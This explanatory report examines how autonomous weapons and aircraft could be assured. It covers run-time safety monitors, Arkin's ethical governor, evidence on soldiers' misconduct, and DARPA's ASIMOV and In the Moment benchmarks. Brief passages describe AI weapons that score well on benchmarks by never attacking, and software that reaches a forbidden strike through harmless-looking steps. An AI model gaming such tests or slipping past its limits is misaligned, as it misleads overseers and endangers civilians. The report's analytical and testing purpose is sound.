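Take the 10,000-foot minimum altitude as an illustration. Suppose that an aircraft is descending at v feet per second, the fallback controller needs t seconds to react, and it can then pull up with a net upward acceleration of a. To avoid going below the minimum, it has to take over while the aircraft's height is still at least:

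10,000 + vt + v²/(2a)

An aircraft that descends at 600 feet per second, reacts after half a second and pulls up at 120 feet per second squared loses 300 feet before it reacts and 1,500 feet while pulling up. The monitor must therefore trigger the fallback at 11,800 feet.

This formula doesn't depend on how the network works. If the height and speed readings are accurate and the fallback performs as assumed, the aircraft stays above 10,000 feet whatever the network commands. Engineers can verify the small monitor and the fallback, which they could never do for the network.

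The argument also works if the rescue sometimes fails. The aircraft drops below the minimum altitude only if the network commands a dangerous dive and the rescue fails. If at most one rescue in 1,000 fails, at most one dangerous dive in 1,000 will take the aircraft below the minimum, however often the network commands them. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence takes 2,995 rescues without a failure, but testers can command the dives themselves, mostly in simulation.

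The X-62A's own safety system monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. Engineers proved it in the late 1990s and left its core unchanged when they added machine learning. Calspan, one of the companies in the programme, says the aircraft's unmodified safety systems are the ultimate protection and that a safety pilot is always aboard to disengage the software under test. During Have Remy, the crew took over whenever an agent exceeded the safety parameters. An official from the research laboratory's programme said this system let the team update an agent and fly it again within hours. Each update made the earlier evidence for the agent invalid, but the team could still rely on the evidence for the safety system.

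Run-time assurance protects only against dangers that someone has turned into a limit, and the limits can conflict. For example, an aircraft that climbs to avoid the ground may climb into another aircraft. The monitor also doesn't improve the network's performance, so an agent that keeps triggering the fallback could be safe but unable to complete its task.

### Limits on what a weapon attacks

A monitor needs something it can measure independently of the network, a limit set in advance, and a safe action to take when the controller reaches that limit. For many attacks, the safe action is simpler than in flight, because the weapon can hold fire. But if a defensive weapon holds fire against an incoming missile, people may die.

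The main obstacle is that no instrument can show whether a person is a lawful target the way an altimeter can show whether an aircraft is too low. A man carrying a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer guarding his animals, or a soldier trying to surrender. To tell them apart, a monitor would need to interpret clothing, movement and context, which would make it about as complex and as hard to verify as the network it was checking.

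Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly reply that simple monitors can still enforce other limits on an attack.

| Limit | What the monitor measures | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only inside a set area | Position | An enemy jams or fakes navigation signals |
| Stop attacking at a set time | Time | The clock is wrong |
| Attack only objects above a set speed | Speed, by radar | A friendly or civilian aircraft is also fast |
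| Attack only lawful targets | No direct measurement exists | A civilian looks like a soldier |

Limits on area and time can greatly reduce harm without making the weapon better at recognising civilians. Suppose a drone wrongly attacks 1% of the civilian vehicles it encounters. If it searches a district all day and meets 1,000 of them, it will attack ten on average. If its commander confines it to one valley for half an hour and it meets 50, the average falls to 0.5. Such limits work best at sea or in empty desert. In a city, a boundary tight enough to exclude civilians may also exclude the enemy.

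Limits on target type are less dependable. A monitor can enforce a rule about speed or size, but a rule such as "attack only tanks" usually relies on the same classifier that may be mistaken. Even a rule based on physical measurements can be wrong. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, and checking that the software applied them correctly would not have revealed this.

The Air Force has begun testing similar limits. A second X-62A project in April 2026, HAVE HOLIDAYS, evaluated safety rules and computing hardware meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that an operator sets.

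### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The Air Force wants to use autonomy software on collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. It plans to have 500 ready for combat by 2032, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. These jets carry no safety pilot, so the fallback has to be automatic or depend on a radio link. The Air Force has already flown a learned agent on another uncrewed jet, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, inside what an officer called a "multi-layer safety framework", according to the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*.

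General Atomics builds one of the new aircraft, the YFQ-42A, and Anduril builds the other, the YFQ-44A. In February 2026, the Air Force announced that it had used a common standard to integrate other companies' autonomy software into both. Air Force Times reported in *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026) that the YFQ-42A followed an operator's commands accurately for more than four hours. The standard makes it easier to replace poor software, but each new combination of software and aircraft needs its own test evidence.

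On 6 April, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. No one was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) reports that, according to company president David Alexander, the standard autopilot had made almost 700,000 flights, but the new one, designed for hard manoeuvres, had made only about 43. With one crash in 43 flights, the new autopilot's true crash rate could have been as high as 11% per flight, at 95% confidence.

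The crash matters for run-time assurance because the new autopilot also applied the limits that protect the aircraft. Even a verified monitor can fail if it uses wrong information about the aircraft. If the aircraft in the earlier illustration is heavier than the computer assumes and can manage an upward acceleration of only 90 feet per second squared, it will need 2,300 feet to recover instead of 1,800. It will drop 500 feet below the minimum even though the monitor triggers as designed.

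Flights resumed on 21 May after a software fix. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, the Air Force officer in charge, told Breaking Defense that the response supported a policy of accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". This is reasonable for an uncrewed aircraft over a desert, where a crash can reveal a fault without killing anyone. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, had also recommended adapting test safety rules to the different risks of uncrewed systems. But the policy depends on finding faults before the aircraft are used in combat, and both companies won production contracts in June, within weeks of flights resuming.

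Later tests covered more of the aircraft's intended work. In July, airmen refuelled YFQ-44As, loaded them with inert missiles and relaunched them in an exercise, while the Air Force's operational test agency collected data, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). In October, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad instructions, and the YFQ-44A's software worked out the manoeuvres and performed simulated combat tasks.

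A YFQ-42A has since fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). The target was digital, so the shot could show that the aircraft can launch a missile, but not that it can tell an enemy fighter from an airliner.

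## Arkin's claim that robots without emotion could act more humanely

Most military tests compare a weapon with a fixed standard, such as a 1% failure rate. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed comparing autonomous weapons with the soldiers they would replace. Soldiers sometimes attack civilians out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge. A robot need not have these emotions, so Arkin argued that it could one day obey the laws of war better than people do, even if it still made mistakes.

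### Why a robot might do better

Arkin set out the argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He expected armies to deploy autonomous robots eventually and wanted engineers to make those robots comply with the law. He gave six reasons why future robots might do better than soldiers in the confusion of battle.

- A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target.
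- Engineers will eventually build sensors that observe a battlefield better than people can, such as radar that penetrates walls.
- Designers can leave out emotions that cloud judgement, such as fear and anger.
- A robot need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thought this had contributed to the US warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
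- A robot can combine information from more sources before firing than a person could in the same time.
- A robot working alongside soldiers could report violations by anyone, and its presence might deter some.

Some of these benefits don't require an autonomous weapon. A soldier who controls a drone from a distant base is also safe enough to wait before firing, and an unarmed camera can record violations. Arkin responds that people have misused remotely piloted aircraft too. Removing emotion also doesn't necessarily prevent overconfidence. The US Air Force's experimental targeting program had no beliefs to defend, yet its confidence stayed high when it was usually wrong.

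Arkin hedged his claim in *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, calling it a thesis of his research for the US Army. He did not expect robots to be perfectly ethical, described his first designs as "very preliminary", and said it was too early to tell whether they would succeed. He listed unsolved problems, including telling combatants from noncombatants, translating treaties into rules a machine can apply, and making clear who is responsible for what the machine does. He also hoped that nobody would ever need such robots.

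### What soldiers reported in Iraq

Arkin drew on a survey by the fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV), which the US Army's Surgeon General sent to Iraq between August and October 2006. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines took part. They answered anonymously, and the survey included questions about battlefield ethics for the first time.

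About 10% of the soldiers and Marines reported mistreating noncombatants. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) defines mistreatment as stealing from a noncombatant, unnecessarily damaging property, or unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone. The 10% figure therefore does not measure unlawful killing, which is the main concern with an autonomous weapon.

Published accounts of the survey do not fully agree. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports that 13% of the soldiers had damaged property unnecessarily and 6% had hit or kicked a noncombatant. A larger survey the next year found almost the same rates, 14% and 6%. The true rates may be higher, since some soldiers would have kept quiet even in an anonymous survey.

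Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and fewer than half would report a team member for unethical behaviour. About one in ten reported mistreating someone, so the Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, was too generous when she told reporters that leaders had kept troops from acting on such thoughts.

The result most useful to Arkin was that soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as those with low levels to report mistreating noncombatants. The same was true of soldiers who had experienced heavy combat and of those who screened positive for a mental health problem.

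Arkin also cited a study of Vietnam veterans. All the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had either seen atrocities or helped to murder noncombatants. These figures combine witnesses with participants, so they are a poor measure of how many men committed crimes, but they suggest that atrocities were more common where the fighting was heavier.

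### Whether anger was the cause

MHAT IV was a cross-sectional survey, meaning it measured everything at one time. Such a survey can show that angry soldiers mistreat civilians more often, but that result has several possible explanations.

- Anger leads soldiers to mistreat civilians.
- Soldiers mistreat civilians and feel angry or guilty afterwards.
- Heavy combat makes soldiers angry and also brings them into contact with more civilians.
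- Angry soldiers are more willing to admit what they did.

Removing anger would prevent mistreatment only if the first explanation is at least partly true. The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a report to Congress, discussed mental health problems in general and favoured something like the second explanation. It said nobody had established that such problems lead to violations, and that troops were more likely to feel guilt or depression about what they had already done.

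Warner and colleagues' survey of 421 soldiers from an infantry brigade in Iraq shows how much the third explanation can matter. Soldiers who screened positive for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had about four times the odds of mistreating noncombatants. When the researchers adjusted for combat exposure, depression, time spent off base and personal background, the odds were the same with or without PTSD. After the adjustment, each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat exposure still went with about 7% higher odds of mistreatment, so a 20-point difference went with nearly four times the odds. These estimates are rough because only 28 soldiers reported mistreating anyone.

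This result doesn't refute Arkin, because the analysis covered PTSD but not anger. Combat might lead to mistreatment by making soldiers angry, and Warner and colleagues mention veterans who described uncontrollable rage after losing a close comrade.

Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013) provide better support for Arkin's claim in *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War*. They found that unethical conduct was much more strongly associated with aggression (a coefficient of 0.30) than with fighting (0.13) or PTSD (0.04). But aggression and mistreating civilians are partly the same behaviour, so a soldier who often hits people would probably score highly on both, whatever he was feeling.

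Anger probably causes some violations, but these studies cannot show how many. Researchers cannot ethically make randomly chosen soldiers angry before a patrol, but they could teach randomly chosen units to control anger and then compare their conduct with that of other units.

### The ethical governor

Arkin's research group designed software called an "ethical governor" to put his idea into practice. It is named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the software that plans a robot's actions and the robot's weapons, and checks each proposed lethal action against a set of limits. It resembles run-time assurance, but many of its limits come from the laws of war and the military's rules of engagement.

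The rules are either prohibitions on certain attacks, such as firing on a hospital, or obligations that come from the mission's orders, such as destroying enemy vehicles in a certain area. A simplified version of the check has four steps.

1. Confirm that people have authorised the mission and that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. Refuse permission if the attack would violate any prohibition.
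3. Refuse permission if no obligation requires the attack.
4. Estimate the collateral damage from each available weapon and firing position, choose the least harmful option that would still work, and refuse permission if even that would do too much harm for the target's military importance.

Suppose an enemy convoy stops 80 metres from a block of flats. A large bomb would damage the flats but a small missile would not, so the governor would rule out the bomb and allow the missile. If the robot carried only bombs, the governor would compare the expected harm to residents with the value that people had assigned to the convoy. The software therefore applies a judgement about proportionality that someone made in advance, which may be out of date.

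Arkin's group demonstrated the governor in computer simulations. In one, an uncrewed aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked an attack because the site was protected. The scenario was based on a 2006 case in which US forces held fire on Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan. The simulation showed that software could apply a rule that people had already applied correctly.

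The simulation also labelled what the robot saw. A real robot would have to recognise the cemetery, the fighters and any mourners for itself. Suppose a robot encounters 1,000 civilians and its recognition software mistakes ten of them for enemy fighters. A governor that applies every rule perfectly could still allow the robot to attack all ten. It would stop an attack only if the software's confidence in the identification was too low or if another rule applied, such as a ban on firing near a school. Testers therefore have to evaluate the recognition software and the governor separately, then together.

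Arkin wanted to keep some things that resemble emotions. His group also designed an "ethical adaptor", which uses a number to represent guilt. If an attack does more harm than the robot predicted, the number rises and the software restricts which weapons the robot may use. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only if the robot registers the harm. For example, if it kills a farmer and records him as a fighter, the number will not change.

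### Three claims that can fail separately

Arkin's argument depends on three claims: emotion causes a measurable share of soldiers' violations, replacing soldiers with robots would prevent those violations, and the robots' new errors would not outweigh the benefit. Any one of these could be false even if the other two were true.

**Emotion causes a measurable share of violations.** Anger could double a soldier's risk of mistreating civilians and still cause a minority of cases. Suppose that 400 of 1,200 soldiers are very angry, that 120 of the 1,200 mistreat civilians, and that the angry soldiers are twice as likely to do so as the others. The angry soldiers then account for 60 of the 120 offenders. If anger causes the whole difference in risk, removing it would halve that number, preventing 30 cases, or a quarter of the total.

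Arkin's own list of possible explanations for war crimes includes many that are not emotions, such as poor training, unclear orders, frequent changes of commander and pressure to kill large numbers of the enemy. He also cites the writer Hugo Slim, who found that armed groups sometimes kill civilians because they think it will help them win, or because they want to punish a population or steal from it.

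Arkin argued that robots would prevent violations driven by motives such as revenge, because these motives are alien to artificial intelligence and nobody should build them into a robot. But people still decide where to send the robot and what it should attack. An officer who wants revenge for a roadside bomb could order a robot to search the nearest village and attack every man carrying a tool that looks like a weapon. The robot's ethical governor might block the attack, but only if its rules covered the case and the officer could not change them.

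Emotions can also prevent killing. Arkin cites the Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed that only 15% of the American soldiers he interviewed about combat in the Second World War had fired at the enemy, though 80% had had the chance. Historians have since questioned Marshall's evidence. But if some soldiers are reluctant to kill, their reluctance probably protects some civilians, and replacing those soldiers with robots would remove that protection.

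**The robots' new errors would not outweigh the benefit.** This claim can be written as an inequality:

E < V × s × r

Robots without emotion would reduce the number of wrongful attacks only if they prevented more emotion-driven attacks than they added through their own errors. Suppose soldiers would commit 40 unlawful attacks on a set of missions, emotion causes 25% of them, and robots would prevent 80% of those. The robots would then prevent eight attacks. If they encountered 10,000 civilians on these missions, they would have to make fewer than eight additional wrongful attacks per 10,000 encounters. By the rule of three, a robot that went through 3,750 realistic, independent encounters without a wrongful attack would meet this limit at 95% confidence.

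No one has reliable values for V, s or r. Testers could do without them by giving soldiers and robots the same tasks in the same conditions and comparing total wrongful attacks. DARPA's ASIMOV programme is one attempt to develop ways of measuring such performance. But a laboratory trial cannot easily reproduce the fear and grief that Arkin thinks lead soldiers to act wrongly. Soldiers would probably behave better there than in war, which would make robots look worse by comparison.

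The human baseline can also improve. In late 2007 and early 2008, the brigade that Warner and colleagues studied received ethics training in which officers showed film clips and led discussions for 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers compared survey answers from before and after the training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
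| Would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |

The drop in hitting and kicking could easily be due to chance. The other changes are much larger, but the study did not randomly assign soldiers to training, and some may only have learned which answers their officers wanted. Still, if even half of the improvement in treatment of property was real, it took very few resources to achieve. An army considering robots should compare them with well-trained soldiers rather than with those surveyed in 2006.

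Average error rates also don't show how errors are distributed. An enraged soldier endangers the people near him, but robots that share software could make the same mistake in many places on the same day, even if their average error rate were no higher than that of soldiers.

### Objections that tests could answer

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, argues that robots cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters. No sensor detects civilian status, and its legal definition is hard to turn into code. Additional Protocol I defines civilians largely by what they are not, and they lose their protection while taking a direct part in fighting. A robot might therefore need to work out why a woman is carrying a heavy bag towards a checkpoint.

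Soldiers also find it difficult to tell civilians from combatants, and Arkin claims only that robots could do better than soldiers. Modern recognition software learns from examples, so it doesn't need a written definition of a civilian. A robot could also wait for more information at a distance where a soldier would feel forced to shoot. Sharkey's objection is therefore about error rates, which testers could measure for soldiers and robots facing the same people. Testers should also count the attackers a robot wrongly spares, because holding fire at a checkpoint may endanger the soldiers behind it.

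Ray Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, raises a related objection in *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay that West Point's Modern War Institute published in October 2026. In Afghanistan in August 2009, his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight when his snipers reported enemy movement. His machine-gun team confirmed it, and intercepted radio messages indicated the enemy was close. Ramos authorised his men to fire, but they hit the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded.

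Ramos concludes that machines should advise people in close combat but not make lethal decisions. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are fewer things to confuse with a target. On a city street, a crouching child might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that a machine computes probabilities but cannot judge what the child is doing.

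His own mistake doesn't clearly support either side of the debate. He doesn't blame it on anger or revenge. The reports he had were consistent but wrong, so a calm robot with the same information might also have fired. He also says that AI might have changed the outcome by pointing out contradictions in the information. This supports using AI as an adviser, but it doesn't show that a person should always make the final decision.

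Testers could stage scenes like the one with the child and compare how often soldiers and robots respond correctly. If soldiers did much better, the results would support Ramos. If robots did better across a wide range of realistic street scenes, he would need to explain why human judgement matters even when it leads to fewer correct decisions. He could answer that soldiers can take responsibility, as he did when he immediately told his commander that the decision had been his, and that no robot could meaningfully do the same.

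Human Rights Watch objects that robots lack compassion, which can stop soldiers from killing. This effect is also partly measurable, because the same soldiers feel both compassion and anger. Researchers could count how often soldiers spare people they should spare and how often they attack people they should not, then compare both counts with a robot's.

Mercy towards lawful targets is harder to score. Suppose a sniper sees an enemy soldier bathing in a river, unarmed and alone. The law usually allows the sniper to shoot, but he may decide not to. A standard test would count this as a missed target. To measure mercy, testers have to decide beforehand which lawful targets they want a weapon to spare.

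Commanders could then turn that decision into a rule, such as holding fire on lone soldiers who pose no immediate threat. A robot might follow the rule more consistently than tired soldiers would. Filler replies in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that the argument for morally superior machines "mistakes consistency for morality", and that machines cannot recognise mercy. He is right that a fixed rule will miss cases that nobody foresaw. But the man in the river would survive whether the sniper felt pity or the robot followed a rule, and testers can at least measure how many people survive.

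### Objections that tests could not settle

Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, pointed out that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on crowds. A dictator who replaced human troops with robots might no longer have to worry about whether they would obey. Human refusal is an unreliable protection, however. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, but other units opened fire and killed many people.

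A supporter of Arkin could reply that an ethical governor would refuse every time and would not fear a court martial. Testers could check this by ordering a robot to attack thousands of simulated crowds, but this would show only that the version they tested refuses. A government that controls the software could remove the rule before sending the robots into the streets, and changing the software on 10,000 robots is much easier than persuading 10,000 soldiers to shoot their neighbours. Language models that refuse certain military requests have the same problem. Whether the protection lasts depends on who can alter the system, which is a matter of political control.

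The dignity objection would remain even if robots killed far fewer civilians. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, develops a version of it in *Robots and Respect*. He argues that people must show some respect for their enemies' humanity even while trying to kill them. A machine cannot recognise anyone as a person, so letting it decide whom to kill may wrong even a lawful target. Sparrow acknowledges that the theoretical basis for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than some critics claim, but thinks it is strong enough to support a ban.

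Older weapons make it hard to say exactly what the objection covers. An artillery crew may never see the people it kills, and a mine explodes regardless of who steps on it. Interviewed in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow says it is hard to get too worried about an anti-tank mine designed to tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle. He also discusses a Russian drone that reportedly killed three civilians in Ukraine after homing in on gas tanks. He is not sure it was fully autonomous, because a person had chosen to attack gas tanks and picked the service station.

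If a person's choice of a particular target is enough to show respect, the objection applies mainly to weapons that search widely and choose among many possible victims. Strict limits on where and for how long a weapon may search would then partly answer the objection. If respect requires someone to consider each person before killing them, the objection would also rule out much ordinary artillery fire.

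The dignity objection is hardest to defend if robots really do save lives. Suppose good trials showed that soldiers would kill ten civilians on a mission and robots would kill six. Someone who rejects the robots on grounds of dignity has to explain why four more civilians should die. They might reply that some ways of killing are wrong whatever the numbers, just as most people would reject torture even if it shortened a war. The trials could not establish how much weight to give dignity.

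Filler believes that commanders must remain responsible for decisions to kill, but he also sees a moral objection to refusing AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm. A commander who knowingly chooses a less accurate human process accepts avoidable deaths. Filler adds that nobody can ethically use a system unless they can reliably understand how it will behave where they will use it. A robot with a better average record than soldiers could still fail this condition if its commander did not know when it would go wrong.

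## DARPA's ASIMOV programme: measuring ethical performance

Testing Arkin's claim that robots could behave better than soldiers requires a way to measure behaviour. DARPA's ASIMOV programme pays researchers to develop one. They are building benchmarks (standard test scenarios with a scoring method) to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how well an autonomous system acts in it. The programme does not build weapons or the software that controls them.

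### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited proposals for two 12-month phases. Researchers start from the Pentagon's five principles for AI, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They divide each principle into narrower attributes and behaviours until they reach "observables", things a computer can record during a test, such as whether a weapon obeyed a no-strike list. The results contribute to "autonomy readiness levels", modelled on the scale engineers use to rate a technology's maturity.

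The software under test must also expose some of its intermediate steps through "test ports", because a weapon can behave correctly for the wrong reason. For example, a drone might hold fire on a wedding only because it failed to detect any people.

Most of the scenarios are simulated. Synthetic images cannot fully reproduce what real sensors detect, but DARPA accepted this limitation because it wanted to measure how a weapon reasons about an attack, not how well it recognises objects. Testing reasoning separately from recognition helps engineers find faults, but a commander needs to know how the weapon performs when it does both.

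DARPA judges the benchmarks by three measures. Coverage is the share of scenarios that a benchmark can evaluate, with targets of 80% in the first phase and 95% in the second. Repeatability is how often it returns the correct level when a scenario changes slightly, with targets of 68% and 95%. Compactness is how few inputs it needs. In DARPA's example of repeatability, 30 of 50 similar scenarios return the same score, which gives 60%. By that calculation, a benchmark that gave every weapon the same score would achieve 100%. None of the three measures compares weapons with people or shows whether a good score predicts good conduct in the field.

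In March 2024, DARPA was seeking $22 million for the programme, up from $5 million the year before, according to Defense One's *The big AI research DARPA is funding this year* (2024). By December, DARPA (2024) had hired seven teams, led by CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales (UNSW). Saab and its partner, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, planned to use a language model to make scenarios harder step by step. UNSW's team, led by a humanities professor, includes lawyers, psychologists and engineers (UNSW, 2025). The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

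In January 2026, DARPA's *ASIMOV* page still described the work in the future tense and gave no results. DARPA does not appear to have published results for the whole programme since then.

### How one benchmark scores a drone

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed published benchmark of this kind. DARPA funded the work, and the team includes researchers from Kitware. The paper uses the same five principles, readiness levels and test ports as ASIMOV, though it does not name the programme.

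REBAR first rates the difficulty of each observable from 0 to 100. In an example for spotting vehicles, the easiest condition among rain, fog, altitude and time of day determines the rating. A drone that finds a vehicle at dusk from 6,000 metres in the thickest fog scores only 10 if it is not raining. The rule is cautious because it gives a weapon no credit for conditions it has not faced.

When the drone passes an observable, it receives a score roughly equal to that observable's difficulty rating. When it fails, it receives no score, and a separate pass rate falls. REBAR then takes the lowest score among the observables the drone passed. Diller and colleagues give an example with three observables.

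| | Rated 30 | Rated 50 | Rated 80 | Score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Passed | Passed | Passed | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | Failed | Passed | Passed | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | | | 40 | 83% |

The drone did worse in the second run, but its score rose from 30 to 50 because it failed the easiest observable. A reader who also sees the pass rate can spot this, but an official who uses only the score would rank the second run higher. Diller and colleagues call the pass rate "confidence", although it is unrelated to the confidence level of a test.

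This example measures visual difficulty more than ethical difficulty, because rain and fog make a tank harder to see but don't make it harder to decide whether to attack one parked beside a clinic. Users can add other factors, such as the number of bystanders, and change the weight of each. This makes REBAR adaptable, but it also means that two armies could give the same drone different scores.

The team tried REBAR on a simulated quadcopter that searched for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reported what it found. They ran 215 configurations, varying the approach direction, the amount of concealment, and the number and position of civilians. The drone recognised objects well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have refrained, even in easy conditions, and Diller and colleagues concluded that it should not be deployed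 where civilians are likely to be present.

An ordinary test of mission success would have missed this fault, so the result is good evidence that a benchmark can expose serious faults. But the team tested only one simple system, which does not show that REBAR could rank two fairly careful weapons. The team also acknowledges that dividing principles into observables takes a lot of expert labour, and that simulation cannot show whether a physical kill switch works.

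Combining several ethical measures into one number causes further problems. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose weighting each measure by how much it varies between simulations. They say casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario. That may help a commander choose between plans that would all kill about the same number of people, but it would be a bad way to judge whether any of them is acceptable.

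The paper's basic formula may not work as intended. A measure is meant to count for less if it varies equally under every plan, but the formula uses entropy, which is highest in that case. The paper also assumes that someone has already designed acceptable ethical measures, which is the problem ASIMOV has to solve.

### In the Moment: matching a human expert

DARPA had already tried another approach in a programme called In the Moment, which began with medical triage, the choice of which casualties to treat first. When announcing the programme, DARPA (2022) noted that two experienced leaders may reasonably make different decisions in the same situation. The researchers therefore tried to make software decide as a particular trusted person would. In *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) describes a score for how closely the software matches that person’s decision-making, which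 would help people judge how far to trust it.

The researchers gave people difficult cases and used their choices to measure attributes such as risk aversion. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes one set of cases, in which each choice is labelled, for example, as high or low in risk aversion. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the software uses a language model to rate how strongly each option reflects the attributes, then a simple calculation to pick the option closest to the chosen person's profile.

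The evaluation team, McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, tested this with 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They measured four attributes:

- how far a medic favours patients who were not to blame for what happened
- how far a medic favours patients from their own unit
- how much weight a medic gives to their own safety
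- whether a medic searches for more casualties or stays with the current ones.

Each participant then saw decisions from software that closely matched their own profile, software that matched it poorly, and unadjusted software. They trusted the software more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.23, so alignment explained about 5% of the variation in trust. Yet when they had to choose between the aligned and unadjusted versions, they delegated to the aligned one 85% of the time.

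DARPA (2023) had planned a second phase on mass-casualty triage. According to Kitware, that phase began in April 2025, extended the work to cybersecurity, and raised the target for how often people should prefer aligned software from 60% to 85%.

These results show only that software can imitate a person's priorities, whether or not those priorities are right. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and the person who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more seriously. The unadjusted software treats the thief first, but after the researchers set it to favour moral merit, it treats the other person. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment, so software that copied a medic's preference for their own unit could get a high alignment score for decisions that break the law.

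In the Moment has evidence that its measurements predict behaviour in other situations, which ASIMOV's three measures lack. McVay and colleagues put participants through virtual-reality emergencies that were less constrained than the earlier cases, and found that the attributes measured in those cases predicted whom participants treated first and whom they evacuated.

### Turning conduct into a measurement

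Weapons testers must first choose what to measure. If they use only one of the obvious measures, whichever it is, a bad weapon can score well.

| Observable | What testers count | How a bad weapon could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful attacks | Attacks per 1,000 encounters with people it must spare | It never attacks |
| Attacks withheld in doubt | Times it holds fire when the target's identity is unclear | It holds fire even when waiting will get soldiers killed |
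| Surrender recognised | Share of surrendering people it spares | It spares anyone with raised hands, including attackers |

Testers therefore need a matching count of the real threats that the weapon wrongly spares.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) examines a sequence of actions in a changing situation, whereas some tests of language models count how often a model refuses an unlawful order. The difference matters because software might refuse an order to bomb a hospital but reach the same result through several steps that each look harmless.

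Someone then has to decide the right answers, preferably before anyone acts. In a staged scene, the person who wrote the script knows whether a man is a farmer or a fighter. For questions of proportionality, testers need a panel of lawyers and commanders to judge. They could automate the panel's work, but someone would still have to establish the right answers. West Point cadets train with software that scores how confident a statistical model is that an action complies with the law. The software can help cadets learn which facts matter, but a test marked by such a model would measure only agreement with the model.

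The panel's members should judge the scenes separately, so that testers can see how far they agree. Suppose two lawyers each label 80% of scenes "hold fire" and 20% "attack", and give the same label to 84% of scenes. If they labelled scenes at random in those proportions, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). Their actual agreement is 16 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 32. This ratio, called Cohen's kappa, is 0.5 here. With agreement that modest, testers should report the disputed scenes separately.

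Testers also have to check that the scores predict conduct outside the benchmark. One way is to score ten versions of a weapon in simulation, run all ten on a test range with actors and dummies, and see whether the versions that did best in simulation also do best there. ASIMOV's second phase includes field data, but mainly to compare synthetic scenes with real sensor readings. Even if the scenes match the readings, the simulator may still omit the situations in which a weapon would go wrong.

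### A trial against soldiers

In talks at the United Nations in 2026, a US official argued that "human judgment and control in armed conflict are often flawed" (Duncan, 2026, *Killer robots are on the horizon*). That may well be true, but it does not show that a machine would do better. To compare the two, testers need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same task in the same conditions.

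There is little published evidence of this kind. In Pentagon figures published in 2024, human analysts clearly outperformed Maven at labelling objects in images. Those figures are too old to describe current software, and they do not show how often the analysts or the software would have attacked the wrong person.

A fair trial would give soldiers and the machine the same scenes, sensor data, orders and time to decide. The scorers should not know which of them acted. Removing names from the files would not ensure this, because scorers could recognise a machine by a response time of a fifth of a second or an unnaturally smooth flight path. They should therefore see only a standard record of what was present, what information was available and what the soldier or machine attacked.

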